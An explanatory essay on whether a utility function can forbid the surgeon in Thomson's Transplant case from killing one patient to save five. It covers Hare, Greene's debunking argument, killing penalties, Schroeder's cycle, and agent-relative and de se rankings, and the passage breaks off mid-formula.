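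In *Moral Thinking* (1981), the British philosopher R. M. Hare built this thought into a general account of moral thinking with two levels. At the intuitive level, people follow fairly simple principles, such as not killing the innocent, which they have learned so thoroughly that they feel guilty about breaking them. At the critical level, they calculate which acts and principles would best satisfy everyone's preferences. Hare imagined an "archangel" with unlimited knowledge and no bias, who could do all his thinking at the critical level, and a "prole" who could do none of it. Real people are somewhere in between. They should use critical thinking to choose their principles and settle conflicts between them, but in an operating room they should normally stick to the principles.

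Hare discussed a case much like Transplant. A homeless man whom nobody knows wanders into a hospital where one patient needs a heart and another needs kidneys. Hare thought doctors in the real world should not kill him, because they could not be sure enough of the consequences, and because good doctors would find the idea unthinkable. If Hare is right, our horror at the killing is not evidence against utilitarianism, because a utilitarian would want people to feel it.

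On this account the surgeon keeps the function that counts lives but rarely consults it. The prohibition is part of his training and character. Hare still judged an act by its own consequences rather than by evaluating the rule the surgeon follows, so an archangel who knew that killing the homeless man would turn out best would kill him.

### Secrecy and the wrong kind of reason

Critics can stipulate that the killing is undetectable, that the surgeon knows this (though no real surgeon could), and that he dies the next day without having told anyone. Then p is zero, and the expected advantage of operating is four lives again. Most people's verdict doesn't change, and if anything, the secrecy makes the surgeon seem worse.

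Some utilitarians accept that secrecy can matter this much. Henry Sidgwick argued in the nineteenth century that an act might be right if done secretly even though it would be wrong to recommend it openly, and Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer defended his view in *Secrecy in Consequentialism* (2010). This view gives little support to someone defending the healthy patient, because it allows that a secret killing might be right.

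The other objection applies even when discovery is likely. The surgeon who counts lives spares the patient because other people would react badly, not because of what the killing would do to the patient. A surgeon who cared only about his hospital's revenue would refrain for the same sort of reason, since a scandal would drive patients away, and so would a surgeon who wanted only to stay out of prison.

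A utilitarian can fairly answer that the third surgeon does count the patient's death, as the loss of one life. But the five rescues outweigh that loss, and the surgeon spares the patient only because killing him would also lead to the deaths of strangers who stay at home out of fear. An honest surgeon would have to give the patient that reason if he asked why he was still alive.

Fear and the other side effects are large only where people object to being used for their organs or misjudge their own odds. Suppose surgeons regularly killed one person to save five, and everyone had the same chance of being healthy or needing an organ. Each person would then be five times as likely to be saved as to be killed. People who cared only about their chances of survival would welcome the practice and have no reason to avoid hospitals. In a society of such people, L would be close to zero and the function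 would recommend the killing. In practice, then, the function's protection of the patient depends on moral attitudes that the function does not include.

Any sensible utility function should include the side effects, and in a real hospital they may well be decisive. But in Transplant as described, the function still ranks killing the patient above refraining.

### Accepting the killing

Anyone who still wants to keep the function has to accept the killing in the stipulated case. J. J. C. Smart came close to doing this in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), written with Bernard Williams. He considered a sheriff who can prevent a deadly riot only by framing an innocent man. Smart admitted he was unhappy with the conclusion that the sheriff should frame the man, but he thought a utilitarian had to accept it if the facts were as described, and he hoped such a case would never arise.

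People who accept the verdict usually add two arguments. One is that the six people in Transplant would presumably all choose the operation if none of them knew who had the healthy organs, because each would have a five-in-six chance of surviving if the surgeon operated and a one-in-six chance if he didn't. Karen Huang, Joshua Greene and Max Bazerman tested this kind of reasoning on volunteers in *Veil-of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good* (2019). Volunteers who had first considered what they would want without knowing their own position were more likely to approve of pushing one man to his death to save five, though most still did not.

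The healthy patient can reply that he never agreed to the gamble. He knows which of the six he is, and he said no. The choice he would have made without knowing may be good evidence that the operation has the better outcome, but it doesn't amount to consent.

The second argument is that we should not trust our judgments about stipulated cases. We learned about murder in a world where murders get found out and surgeons make mistakes, and we may be unable to ignore that even when told to. Arseny Ryazanov and colleagues tested this in *Intuitive Probabilities and the Limitation of Moral Imagination* (2018), with seven studies and 968 participants. They told participants that an action in a trolley-style case would certainly have a particular result, then asked how likely the result really was. Participants substituted their own estimates, which affected their moral judgments.

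This is good evidence that some of the resistance to killing one person to save five comes from doubt that the five would be saved. It is a weaker defense of killing the healthy patient. Such doubts would have to explain why nearly everyone rejects the operation, including philosophers who have thought about the stipulations for years, and why people don't become much more tolerant of the surgeon as the story gets more explicit. If we distrust judgments about impossible cases, we should also distrust the judgment that the surgeon ought to operate in one.

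### How many people accept it

No large survey has settled how common the verdict on Transplant is. The two best-known ones were about Thomson's Footbridge case instead, in which the only way to stop a trolley from killing five people is to push a large man off a bridge into its path. Like the healthy patient, the large man is in no danger until someone uses his body to save the others.

David Bourget and David Chalmers surveyed academic philosophers in 2020 and reported the results in *Philosophers on Philosophy* (2023). They received answers from 1,785 people, mostly at universities in English-speaking countries. About 63% accepted or leaned toward turning the trolley in Switch, and 13% toward leaving it alone. In Footbridge, 22% favored pushing the man and 56% opposed it. The rest gave other answers, such as "undecided". About 31% accepted or leaned toward consequentialism, so a fair number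 of consequentialists seem not to endorse the push.

The public is more willing to sacrifice one person, at least online. In *Universals and Variations in Moral Decisions Made in 42 Countries by 70,000 Participants*, Edmond Awad and colleagues (2020) asked visitors to a website about three cases. On average, 81% approved of sacrificing one person in Switch, 72% in Loop and 51% in Footbridge. In Loop, the trolley turns onto a side track that leads back to the five, and it stops only because it hits the one. The order was the same in every country, but approval of pushing the man in Footbridge varied widely.

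These participants chose to visit a site about moral dilemmas, so they don't represent their countries. Even so, 51% is far from the near-unanimous rejection that Thomson reported for Transplant. Either people judge the surgeon more harshly than the man on the bridge, perhaps because a doctor owes something to his patients, or Thomson's listeners were an unusual group. We can't tell which from the surveys, since neither included the surgeon.

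The results also don't show whether the killing is wrong, since a majority can be mistaken. But they are evidence that not everyone agrees about Footbridge-style killings.

### Greene's debunking argument

Joshua Greene, a psychologist and philosopher at Harvard, thinks that explaining why people make these judgments can show that some of them deserve little weight. In *An fMRI Investigation of Emotional Engagement in Moral Judgment* (2001), he and his colleagues ran two experiments, each scanning the brains of nine people as they considered 60 dilemmas. The dilemmas they called "personal" included Footbridge and a case of taking one person's organs to give to five others. Brain areas associated with emotion were more active during these than during "impersonal" dilemmas such as Switch. The researchers reported results for each group of dilemmas, not for the organ case alone.

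Later experiments tested which feature triggers the response. In *Pushing Moral Buttons* (2009), Greene and colleagues found that 31% of participants approved of pushing the man off the footbridge by hand, while 63% approved of dropping him through a trapdoor with a distant switch. In both versions, the man dies and his body stops the trolley. The difference seems to be what Greene calls personal force, force that comes directly from the agent's muscles.

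Greene set out the moral argument most fully in *Beyond Point-and-Shoot Morality* (2014). Much of our resistance to pushing the man depends on personal force. But whether a killer uses his hands or a switch makes no moral difference, and hardly anyone would say it does. So the resistance is partly a response to something irrelevant, and we should trust it less. Greene compares emotional reactions to a camera's automatic settings, which work well in the conditions they were made for. For unfamiliar problems we need manual mode, or slow, deliberate reasoning, which Greene believes favors consequentialism.

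Applied to Transplant, the argument would be that we recoil from the surgeon because he cuts a man open with his own hands. That may explain some of the reaction. But the surgeon could kill without personal force by pressing a button that fills the patient's room with gas, leaving the organs unharmed, and this doesn't seem to make the killing acceptable. Even in Greene's experiment, more than a third of participants did not approve of using the trapdoor, so personal force can't be the whole explanation there either.

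Selim Berker made a more general criticism in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience* (2009). The argument needs the premise that personal force is morally irrelevant, which no brain scan can establish. We believe it because it seems obvious when we think about cases, and we use the same method to conclude that the surgeon must not kill. Once we have the premise, Berker argued, the neuroscience adds nothing to the argument. Greene could reply that experiments still help us find out which features people respond to, since people often don't know. That seems right, but the argument then depends on finding an irrelevant feature behind each judgment we want to dismiss. Nobody has found one that accounts for the whole reaction to Transplant.

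Later research has also complicated the early psychological findings. In the 2001 study, people who approved of a personal killing took longer to answer, as if they had to overcome an emotion. In *A Reanalysis of the Personal/Impersonal Distinction in Moral Psychology Research* (2009), Jonathan McGuire and colleagues found that this pattern depended on a few dilemmas in which almost everybody quickly rejected the killing. In *The Intuitive Greater Good* (2019), Bence Bago and Wim De Neys asked people for an immediate answer under time pressure and then let them reconsider. Most of those who ended up favoring the sacrifice had favored it from the start, so they had not needed slow reasoning to reach that answer.

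Approval of such killings also doesn't show much concern for saving lives. *'Utilitarian' Judgments in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Do Not Reflect Impartial Concern for the Greater Good* (Guy Kahane and colleagues, 2015) found that people who approved were no more inclined to help distant strangers or to give up their own interests for others, but were more lenient toward ordinary selfish wrongdoing. Some people who would let the surgeon operate may just be less bothered by killing. If so, their verdict is no better evidence about the right utility function than the horror Greene wants to set aside.

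## Adding a penalty for killing to the function

If the surgeon must not kill even in complete secrecy, the function has to depend on the killing itself. Counts of survivors and sums of well-being use only narrow outcomes, so they cannot distinguish killing the patient for organs from giving the five a scarce drug.

Maximizing works just as well when outcomes are broad enough to include the act itself. Philosophers now usually understand outcomes this way, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing*. The philosopher A. C. Ewing wrote in 1948 that "breaking a promise is intrinsically bad", and a utility function over broad outcomes can treat killing as intrinsically bad too.

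Adding a penalty for killing answers a common objection to consequentialism, that nobody should commit a murder even to prevent two deaths. Schroeder (2007), in *Teleology, Agent-Relative Value, and 'Good'*, points out that this objection depends on the assumption that murders are no worse than other deaths. A consequentialist can hold that one murder is worse than two deaths.

The simplest function of this kind is

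U = S − kK

where S is the number of survivors, K is the number of killings in the outcome, whoever commits them, and k is the penalty for each killing. The victim's death already lowers S by one, so k measures how much worse a killing is than a death from illness. If k is zero, the function just counts survivors.

### The four test cases

| Case | First option | Second option | First option ranks higher |
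|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue | Save the five: 5 | Save the one: 1 | For every k |
| Switch | Turn the trolley: 5 − k | Let it run: 1 | If k is below 4 |
| Transplant | Operate: 5 − k | Refrain: 1 | If k is below 4 |
| Prevention | Kill the one: 5 − k | Refuse: 1 − 5k | For every k |

Rescue involves no killing, so the function still gives a higher score to saving the five. In Transplant, refraining scores higher than operating when k is greater than 4. If k is 5, for example, operating scores 0 and refraining scores 1.

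The same penalty is a problem in Switch. A passer-by who turns the trolley kills the person on the side track, in the ordinary sense of the word, but nobody kills the five if the trolley runs on by accident. Any k large enough to protect the healthy patient therefore makes the function rank turning the trolley below letting it run. The function could pass this test only with a narrower definition of killing.

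The penalized function does better with Foot's original driver, who will himself kill the five unless he steers away. Steering scores 5 − k and driving on scores 1 − 5k, so steering ranks higher for any penalty k. This fits Foot's explanation that the driver must choose between injuring one person and injuring five, not between injuring one and failing to help five.

### How large the penalty must be

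With n patients instead of five, operating scores n − k and refraining still scores 1, so the penalty k must be greater than n − 1. Since one donor can supply organs to about eight people, a penalty slightly above 7 would protect the patient in any ordinary hospital.

But this limit depends on how many organs a body contains. Foot also mentioned killing someone to make a serum from the body, and a serum might cure any number of people. If k is 1,000, the function forbids the killing when the serum would save 1,000 patients and requires it when the serum would save 1,002. Raising k only increases the number of patients at which the function requires the killing. Only an infinite penalty would forbid the killing however many people were dying, and an infinite penalty causes problems whenever an act carries some risk of killing.

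Philosophers disagree about whether a prohibition on killing should have exceptions. Deontologists hold that some acts are wrong even when they would have the best consequences. Absolutists among them allow no exceptions, and Kant endorsed the saying "do justice though the world perish". Threshold deontologists, such as Michael Moore, think a prohibition holds only until the consequences of obeying it become terrible enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) gives the example of torturing an innocent person, which might be wrong if it would save two lives but permissible if it would save a thousand.

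The main reason to accept a threshold is that absolutism looks fanatical in extreme cases. Johnson, a philosopher at Oberlin College, describes people who are convinced that it is wrong to kill a healthy person to save five dying patients but can't believe it would be wrong to kill one bystander to save millions. A finite k can be consistent with both judgments.

It is hard to justify setting the threshold at 1,000 lives rather than 900 or 2,000. A threshold deontologist can answer that the threshold may be real without being precise, but a utility function needs an exact value for k.

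Larry Alexander raised another problem for thresholds. Suppose the number of people in danger is one short of the threshold. It seems someone could then drag one more person into danger, reach the threshold, and kill an innocent person to save them all. The penalty function gives nobody a reason to do this, because the extra person would have survived anyway, so endangering and then rescuing him adds no survivors. But once enough people are in danger, however they got there, killing can still have the higher utility.

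A penalty also works differently from a simple threshold when there are several victims. Killing m people to save n others scores n − km, and refraining scores m. Killing ranks higher only if

n / m > k + 1.

So the function depends on the ratio of people saved to people killed. In the simple version of threshold deontology, ordinary consequentialism applies once enough lives are at stake. If the threshold is 1,000 lives, it could be right to kill 900 people to save 1,000. With a penalty of even 1, the function would rule this out.

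Some evidence suggests that ordinary judgments follow the ratio too. Ryazanov, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond killing one to save five*, asked 110 people about plans to save others from a terrorist attack by killing bystanders. Each participant read one version. 27% favored killing 99 people to save 100, compared with 48% for killing one to save two and 80% for killing one to save 100. In a further study, the researchers kept the ratio at two to one but raised the numbers to killing 10 to save 20 and killing 100 to save 200. This made no significant difference, though the samples were too small to rule out a modest effect.

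These results suggest that many people are not absolutists, but they don't show what k should be. In another of the studies, about 80% favored destroying a misfired missile when the explosion would kill one person and save two. For someone who accepts that and follows the penalty function, k must be below 1, which is far too low to protect the healthy patient. But the missile case is closer to Switch than to Transplant, because the victim's death contributes nothing to the rescue. People may well assign a larger penalty to killing someone for his organs.

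### Saving people from murder or from illness

Suppose a doctor is driving through remote country with medicine for five people who will die today without it. She learns that a murderer is on his way to kill a man in another village. She has time to get the man to safety or to deliver the medicine, but not both.

If she saves the man, the five die of their illness and no one is killed, so the outcome scores 1. If she saves the five, the murderer kills the man, so the outcome scores 5 − k. These are the same scores as refraining and operating in Transplant. Any k large enough to stop the surgeon from taking the patient's organs also requires the doctor to leave five people to die.

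This violates the second demand on the function, that it rank saving more lives above saving fewer when doing so doesn't require killing anyone. By delivering the medicine, the doctor would fail to prevent a killing but would not kill anyone herself. The function subtracts k whether she kills someone or fails to prevent a killing.

Increasing k to strengthen the prohibition makes this worse. Preventing a killing adds 1 + k to the score, 1 for the life saved and k for the penalty avoided, while preventing a death from illness adds only 1. If k is 8, a government following the function would choose a program that prevents one murder over a program that prevents eight deaths from heart disease. If k is 1,000, it would choose to prevent one murder over 1,000 deaths from heart disease.

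Preventing a murder may deserve some priority, because a murder is a wrong as well as a death and may cause more fear and grief. But the fear and grief can go into the function separately, and they wouldn't always make one murder worse than five deaths. The man in the village and the five patients each stand to lose the rest of their lives, so it is hard to justify letting the five die to prevent the murderer from committing one more wrong.

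With a smaller penalty, the function would leave fewer sick people to die in order to prevent a murder, but it would also allow the healthy patient to be killed to save fewer people. The largest number of sick people it would leave to die to prevent a murder is always the same as the largest number it would forbid saving by killing someone. To treat the two choices differently, the function would have to take into account who does the killing, or how.

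### Killing to prevent killings

The penalty does even worse in Prevention, where a villain will kill five people unless someone else kills one. The killing scores 5 − k and refusing scores 1 − 5k. The difference is

(5 − k) − (1 − 5k) = 4 + 4k.

Killing therefore ranks higher for every k, and the penalty meant to discourage it widens the margin as k grows. A count of survivors alone favors the killing by 4. With the penalty, the margin is 24 if k is 5 and 4,004 if k is 1,000.

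The terrorist plans that Ryazanov and colleagues described have the same structure, because the people who need saving are about to be killed in an attack. Killing 99 bystanders to save 100 people would reduce the number of killings by one, so the function ranks it above doing nothing for every k, although most participants did not favor it.

Philosophers call a prohibition a constraint if it holds even when breaking it would prevent more violations of the same kind. Not all constraints concern killing. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most people think Abe should keep his promise even if breaking it would prevent Bert and Carl from breaking theirs. Penalizing each broken promise doesn't produce that verdict, because Bert and Carl would incur two penalties and Abe only one.

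Robert Nozick described this problem in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), where he used the term "utilitarianism of rights" for a theory that tries to minimize the total number of rights violations. The penalty function applies this theory to a single right, the right not to be killed. The Fraser Institute's *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2022) recounts his example of a mob that will go on a rampage and violate many people's rights unless someone violates the rights of one innocent person. A utilitarian of rights would sacrifice the innocent person.

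Nozick thought this misunderstood what rights are for. He saw them as side constraints, which rule out certain options before anyone compares the rest. Rights protect each person from being used as a tool for other people's purposes, and using one person to prevent others from being used would still violate that protection.

*Nozick on Rights* (2019), a set of University of Virginia lecture slides, asks students why, if we care about a constraint, we shouldn't care how often people violate it. Philosophers call this objection the paradox of deontology. One response is that wrongs done to different people do not add up, because nobody suffers the total. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the same reasoning seems to imply that deaths do not add up either. That leads back to Taurek's view, and the function would lose its goal of saving more lives.

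The economist Amartya Sen thought rights should also count as goals. In *Rights and Agency* (1982), he proposed a "goal rights system", in which respecting or violating rights affects how good an outcome is. In his main example, a gang is planning to beat up a shopkeeper named Ali. Ali's friend Donna can find out where he is and warn him only by breaking into another man's room. Sen thought she should do it. If rights only constrained each person's own conduct, Donna would have to respect the other man's privacy, and Ali's right not to be beaten would give her no reason to act.

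Sen's example is persuasive partly because breaking into a room is much less serious than a beating. In Prevention, the violations on both sides are killings, so counting them favors killing the one. Sen saw that a concern for rights might need more than a count of violations that is the same for everyone, and he also allowed the value of an outcome to depend on the position of the person evaluating it.

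### Schroeder's three would-be killers

Prevention is difficult to handle even with a more complicated ranking of outcomes than one that subtracts a fixed amount for each killing. Schroeder (2006) showed why in *Not So Promising After All*, using a case about three men named Franz, Hans and Jens.

Suppose Franz can stop Hans and Jens from committing one murder each, but only by committing a murder himself. To forbid this, a function could rank a murder by Franz as worse than one by Hans and one by Jens combined. But now suppose Hans can stop Franz from murdering someone by committing a murder himself. The function would require Hans to do it, because it ranks a murder by Franz as much worse. Schroeder notes that there is nothing special about Franz, whom he picked arbitrarily. If Franz may not kill to prevent murders, the same rule should apply to Hans and Jens.

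In *Consequentialism and the Agent's Point of View*, Howard (2022) sets out the conflict as a short proof. H stands for the outcome in which only Hans kills, HF for the outcome in which Hans and Franz both kill, and so on, and > means "is better than".

1. FJ > H, because Hans must not kill to stop Franz and Jens.
2. H > HF, because it is better if Franz does not kill as well.
3. HF > J, because Jens must not kill to stop Hans and Franz.
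4. J > FJ, because, again, it is better if Franz does not kill as well.

Put together, these give

FJ > H > HF > J > FJ.

The ranking runs in a circle. A utility function would have to give FJ a higher number than itself, which is impossible.

The proof doesn't use k or the number of survivors, so no choice of penalty can avoid its conclusion. It applies to any ranking of these outcomes that is agent-neutral, meaning the same for everyone. Steps 2 and 4 require only that an outcome gets better if we remove one of its killings and change nothing else. The proof doesn't assume that any two killings are worse than any one killing, which would directly imply that Hans should kill.

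Someone could still object that H and HF differ in more than whether Franz kills. When Hans kills to stop the others, he sacrifices one person to save two, whereas in HF he may just be committing an ordinary murder. A broad outcome can include this difference. *Iterating Badness in the Paradox of Deontology* (2017) describes a proposal of this sort by Kieran Setiya, who argues that if you should not harm one person to benefit others, you should not want anyone else to do so either. Everyone could then agree that a killing committed to prevent two murders is worse than the two murders, which would block step 2 without giving Hans and Jens different rankings. In *Setiya on consequentialism and constraints* (2021), Cox and Hammerton reply that the proposal fails to capture some features of constraints.

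A simple numerical penalty can also rank killing above refusing to kill. Let P be the penalty for killing one person to save others, and suppose that five surgeons in five hospitals are each about to kill a healthy patient to save five sick ones. You can stop them all, but only by killing someone else. If you do, the five healthy patients survive and the 25 sick ones die, so the outcome scores 5 − P. If you refuse, the 25 sick patients and your would-be victim survive, but the surgeons kill the five healthy patients, so the outcome scores 26 − 5P. Killing ranks higher if P is greater than 5.25, and P must be greater than 4 to protect the patient in Transplant.

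The function could impose an even larger penalty on killings committed to prevent sacrificial killings. But then someone might be able to prevent five such killings by committing one, and the function would need another penalty for that.

The proof also relies on the assumption that Hans and Jens should rank the outcomes the same way. Most philosophers who want to keep both the constraint and the idea of maximizing give up this assumption. Hans may then rank a killing he commits as worse than two killings by other people, and Jens may do the same for his own.

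## Letting the ranking depend on who acts and when

If Hans and Jens may rank the same outcomes differently, the circle in Schroeder's case disappears. The simplest way to allow this is to give each person a separate utility function that penalizes only that person's killings:

U_i = S − kK_i

Here i is the person choosing, S is still the number of survivors, and K_i is the number of killings i commits. Philosophers call such a ranking agent-relative because it may depend on who is choosing.

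Suppose that k is 5 and that Hans, Franz and Jens each threaten a different victim. The functions for Hans and Jens then give these scores:

| Who kills | Hans's function | Jens's function |
|---|---|---|
| Jens only | 2 | −3 |
| Franz and Jens | 1 | −4 |
| Hans only | −3 | 2 |
| Hans and Franz | −4 | 1 |

Hans ranks the outcome in which Franz and Jens kill above the one in which he kills to stop them, and Jens likewise ranks the outcome in which Hans and Franz kill above the one in which he kills to stop them. No ranking shared by both men could combine these judgments with the idea that removing a killing makes an outcome better, but each man's own ranking respects that idea and contains no cycles.

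The new function also gives the common verdict on Prevention. Killing the one scores 5 − k and refusing scores 1, because the villain's five killings no longer count against the person choosing. Any k above 4 therefore forbids the killing, as it does in Transplant. The function also gives a better verdict on the doctor in remote country, who can either bring medicine to five patients or save one man from a murderer. Delivering the medicine now scores 5 and saving the man scores 1, since she would not be the one committing the murder.

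Switch is no easier to handle than before. The passer-by who turns the trolley does the killing himself, so turning it still scores 5 − k, while letting it run scores 1.

### Killing now to avoid killing later

A hired killer plans to murder five people next week and is sure that he will go through with it. If he kills a passer-by in front of a police officer today, he will be in prison next week and the five will live. Suppose no lesser crime would keep him locked up long enough.

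Killing the passer-by scores 5 − k. Refraining scores 1 − 5k, because all five later killings are his own. The first score is higher for every k, by 4 + 4k, the same margin as when a shared penalty applied to Prevention. He obviously ought to kill nobody, today or next week. But if he is right that he will otherwise kill the five, the function ranks murdering the passer-by above refraining.

To forbid this, the penalty has to depend on the time of the choice as well as on the person choosing:

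U_i,t = S − kK_i,t

K_i,t counts only the killings that i commits through what he does at time t. Killing the passer-by still scores 5 − k, but the score for refraining becomes 1. Dougherty (2011), in *Agent-neutral deontology*, points out that a constraint on killing must be relative to time if it is to forbid an agent from killing to prevent his own killings at other times.

The time index also helps with harm you have already done. Emet (2010), in *Agent-Relative Restrictions and Agent-Relative Value*, imagines that you have deliberately injured a patient, who will die of the injury unless you help. Someone else has injured two other patients in the same way, and you can help either your victim or those two. Without the time index, helping your victim scores 1 and helping the other two scores 2 − k, so any k above 1 favors your victim. Emet thinks it self-centered to prefer that outcome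 just because you caused the injury. With the index, the past injury no longer affects the comparison, so the function favors helping the two.

Not everyone wants a time index for every prohibition. Douglas Portmore, one of the main defenders of agent-relative consequentialism, suggests that each of us might aim to minimize the number of promises we ourselves break. Someone with that aim should break one promise today if this is the only way to keep two equally important ones tomorrow, which seems sensible. An earlier draft of Portmore's *Consequentializing Constraints* objects to some agent-neutral accounts of constraints partly because of their verdicts on cases like this. Killing looks different, since the passer-by gains nothing if the killer kills fewer people next week. Still, the verdict on the hired killer is less secure than the one on Prevention.

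The time index has an odd effect on planning. Suppose the surgeon learns on Monday that a suitable healthy patient will come in on Tuesday. His Monday function doesn't penalize Tuesday's killings, so it gives 5 to operating on Tuesday and 1 to refraining. If a pill would remove his scruples overnight, the function ranks taking it above not taking it. On Tuesday, the same formula ranks refraining above operating.

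A smaller penalty j for one's own later killings would prevent this if j were above 4. But the hired killer then incurs a penalty of 5j by refraining, so k must be above 4 + 5j to protect the passer-by. If j is 5 and k is 30, the function ranks killing one person today as worse than killing five next week, but better than killing six. A larger k raises the number of later killings needed to reverse the ranking, but a large enough number still reverses it.

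### Agents who work against each other

A shared utility function assigns each outcome a single value, so everyone who follows it has the same goal. An agent-relative function assigns each outcome a separate value for each agent, so two people can follow the same formula perfectly and still try to bring about opposite outcomes.

A nurse who sees what the surgeon is about to do in Transplant could call security. One person survives if she calls, and five survive if she stays silent. Her own function applies no penalty for silence because she kills nobody, so it ranks silence above calling, 5 to 1. If the surgeon has doubts, her function even gives her a reason to encourage him, while his gives him a reason to ignore her.

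We could add a penalty j for killings by other people. The nurse would then call security if j were above 4. But the doctor with the medicine would face the same penalty if she failed to stop the murderer, so she would have to let her five patients die, which is the problem that made the shared penalty unattractive.

Sometimes agent-relative functions even lead to an outcome that everyone involved ranks below another they could have reached together. Suppose two drivers have lost control of their trams, and three people are standing in front of each tram. Each driver has time to shout one warning. If a driver shouts to the people in front of her own tram, one of them will hear and jump clear. If she shouts to the people in front of the other tram, two will.

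With k at 5, a driver adds 6 to her score by warning someone on her own track, 1 for the survivor and 5 for the killing she avoids. She adds only 2 by warning the two people on the other track. So both drivers shout to their own tracks, two people survive, and each driver kills two, for a score of 2 − 10 = −8. If both had shouted to the other track, four people would have survived and each driver would have killed one, for a score of 4 − 5 = −1.

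Derek Parfit described this problem in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) and called theories that have it "directly collectively self-defeating". His main examples were parents who give priority to their own children. The drivers could avoid the problem by agreeing to help each other and keeping the agreement, but their utility functions give them no reason to keep it.

### What the scores measure

If U_i doesn't measure how good an outcome is, what it does measure is unclear. Amartya Sen offered an answer in two papers from 1982 and 1983. He proposed that the goodness of a state of affairs can depend on the evaluator's position in it, which he called evaluator relativity. Someone who committed a killing may therefore have good reason to evaluate it differently from someone who only heard about it.

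A ranking that depends on who acts need not be a matter of taste. Sen later discussed how the sun and the moon look about the same size from the earth. The observation depends on where the observer stands, but anyone standing there would make it. Similarly, anyone in Hans's position should rank a killing by Hans as worse than two killings by other people, whatever Hans feels.

Mark Schroeder objected that we have no ordinary idea of "good relative to Hans". "Good for Hans" means what benefits Hans, and a theory that told everyone to pursue their own benefit would be egoism. "Good from Hans's point of view" usually means what Hans believes to be good, and Hans may be mistaken. Nathan Howard quotes Schroeder's comparison with egoism in *Consequentialism and the Agent's Point of View*. Many people find it compelling that we may always bring about the most good. The claim that you may always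 bring about what is best *for you* uses a different concept, so it isn't compelling for the same reason. "Good relative to you" seems to have the same problem.

Portmore's account avoids the unfamiliar phrase by starting with reasons for preference. An outcome ranks higher for Hans if he has more reason to prefer it. *Consequentializing Constraints* (Portmore 2021) describes consequentialism as a theory that first determines what ends each agent should have, which can differ from person to person, and then how the agent should act to achieve them. Hans should aim not to commit murder himself and give this priority over minimizing murders in general. Other ends still count, so a large enough benefit could in principle justify breaking a constraint.

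Portmore explains in *Précis* that he gave up utilitarianism for this view because he thinks agents always have decisive reason to do what morality requires, and utilitarianism requires unreasonable sacrifices. A ranking based on each agent's reasons seems well suited to keeping moral requirements in line with what agents have decisive reason to do.

Schroeder's objection matters less for designing a utility function than for defending one. The surgeon can maximize U_i without calling the result "good" in any sense. But if he adopted a utility function because he thought doing what is best could never be wrong, he needs another reason to keep using U_i. Portmore can say that bringing about the outcome one has most reason to prefer is never wrong. That is plausible, but it is a claim about the agent's reasons, and critics can deny that Hans has more reason to prefer two murders by other people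 to one by himself.

### A penalty in the first person

Howard thinks consequentialists can explain constraints without making goodness relative to anyone. His proposal starts from the fact that expected utility depends on how a chooser thinks about the possible outcomes, not only on what would actually happen.

In his example, aliens are about to destroy the world, and Lois Lane's phone has enough power for one call. She can call Superman or Clark Kent, but doesn't know they are the same man. She assigns a utility of 10 to Superman's arrival and 1 to Clark Kent's, and is 99% sure that the one she calls will be the one who comes. The expected utility is therefore 9.91 for calling Superman and 1.09 for calling Clark Kent. The same man will almost certainly turn up either way, but Lois would be making a mistake if she called Clark Kent, whom she thinks of as an office worker.

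Howard argues that "I kill someone" and "Franz kills someone" can differ in the same way, even when Franz is the one thinking both. Only Franz can have the first thought about himself. He could have the second without realizing it was about him, for example if he saw himself in a mirror and took the reflection for a stranger. Howard's view, which he calls *de se* consequentialism (from the Latin for "of oneself"), is that a killing is worse when it enters the deliberation in the first person.

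When Hans deliberates, the outcome in which he and Franz both kill appears as "I kill and Franz kills", which ranks below "I kill" alone. When Jens deliberates, the same event appears as "Hans kills and Franz kills", which ranks above "I kill". Schroeder's proof works only if these are a single outcome with a single utility. Howard counts them as two, so the comparisons no longer form a circle.

Everyone can then use one scale of value, on which first-person killings rank lower than third-person ones. Howard allows that, for reasons to do with time, killings that the agent thinks of as happening now may need similar treatment. However, a person who knows who he is should act the same way under this scale as under an agent-relative function. The nurse thinks of the operation as something the surgeon does, so a penalty on first-person killings gives her no reason to stop him.

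Emet's main objection applies to any view on which we should be especially opposed to our own killings. He assumes that we should disfavor worse outcomes more. If my murdering John is worse relative to me than George's murdering him, then I should disfavor my murdering John more. Emet finds that odd. We may have more control over our own wrongdoing, or more guilt to fear from it, but neither makes the wrongdoing itself worse. And since a constraint forbids one murder even to prevent five or fifty, the difference in disfavor would have to be enormous.

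Emet also compares wrongdoing with helping. If either you or Jane could help a stranger, and Jane would do it slightly better, it would be vain to insist on doing it yourself. If we shouldn't favor our own good deeds over other people's, we need an explanation of why we should disfavor our own bad deeds so much more than theirs. Emet thinks the most plausible defense of a constraint appeals to the victim's dignity or rights, and a killing by George threatens those as much as a killing by me.

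Christopher Howard, a different philosopher from Nathan Howard, has argued that agent-relative consequentialists can accommodate constraints only by getting other normative facts wrong. Hammerton (2025), in *Constraints without tears for consequentialists*, replies that this objection relies on faulty intuitions that come from misunderstanding the theory. People can easily mistake "worse relative to Hans" for a claim that the world would be worse, which no agent-relative theorist needs to make. But the reply doesn't help with the nurse, because her function does favor letting the surgeon kill.

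### What bystanders should prefer

In *Must Consequentialists Kill?* (2018), Setiya challenges the whole repair by arguing that nobody should want such a killing, whoever commits it. He rejects the usual assumption that constraints require agent-relative rankings. *Iterating Badness in the Paradox of Deontology* explains that the preference makes no essential reference to the role of the person who has it, so the nurse should prefer that the surgeon leave the patient alone for the same reason the surgeon should.

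Dougherty had defended a similar position a few years earlier. The usual constraint covers only an agent's own conduct, forbidding her to kill even to stop other people from killing. Dougherty's version gives every agent the same aim, which is to ensure that nobody kills for that purpose. A bystander should therefore oppose such a killing and stop it if she can. This also answers the complaint that people who respect constraints care only about avoiding wrongdoing themselves, because they would oppose the killing no matter who committed it.

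Dougherty also turns the idea into a ranking of outcomes, in which an outcome with one killing that prevents two others is worse, other things equal, than an outcome with the two. He offers this ranking to show that a consequentialist could forbid the killing without agent-relative values. He doesn't think the ranking is correct, but he doesn't find it absurd.

A ranking like this avoids Schroeder's circle because removing a killing doesn't always make an outcome rank higher. Two numbers are enough to define one, such as −2 for any outcome with two ordinary murders and −3 for any outcome with one preventive murder.

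A simple function in this spirit is

U = S − PD

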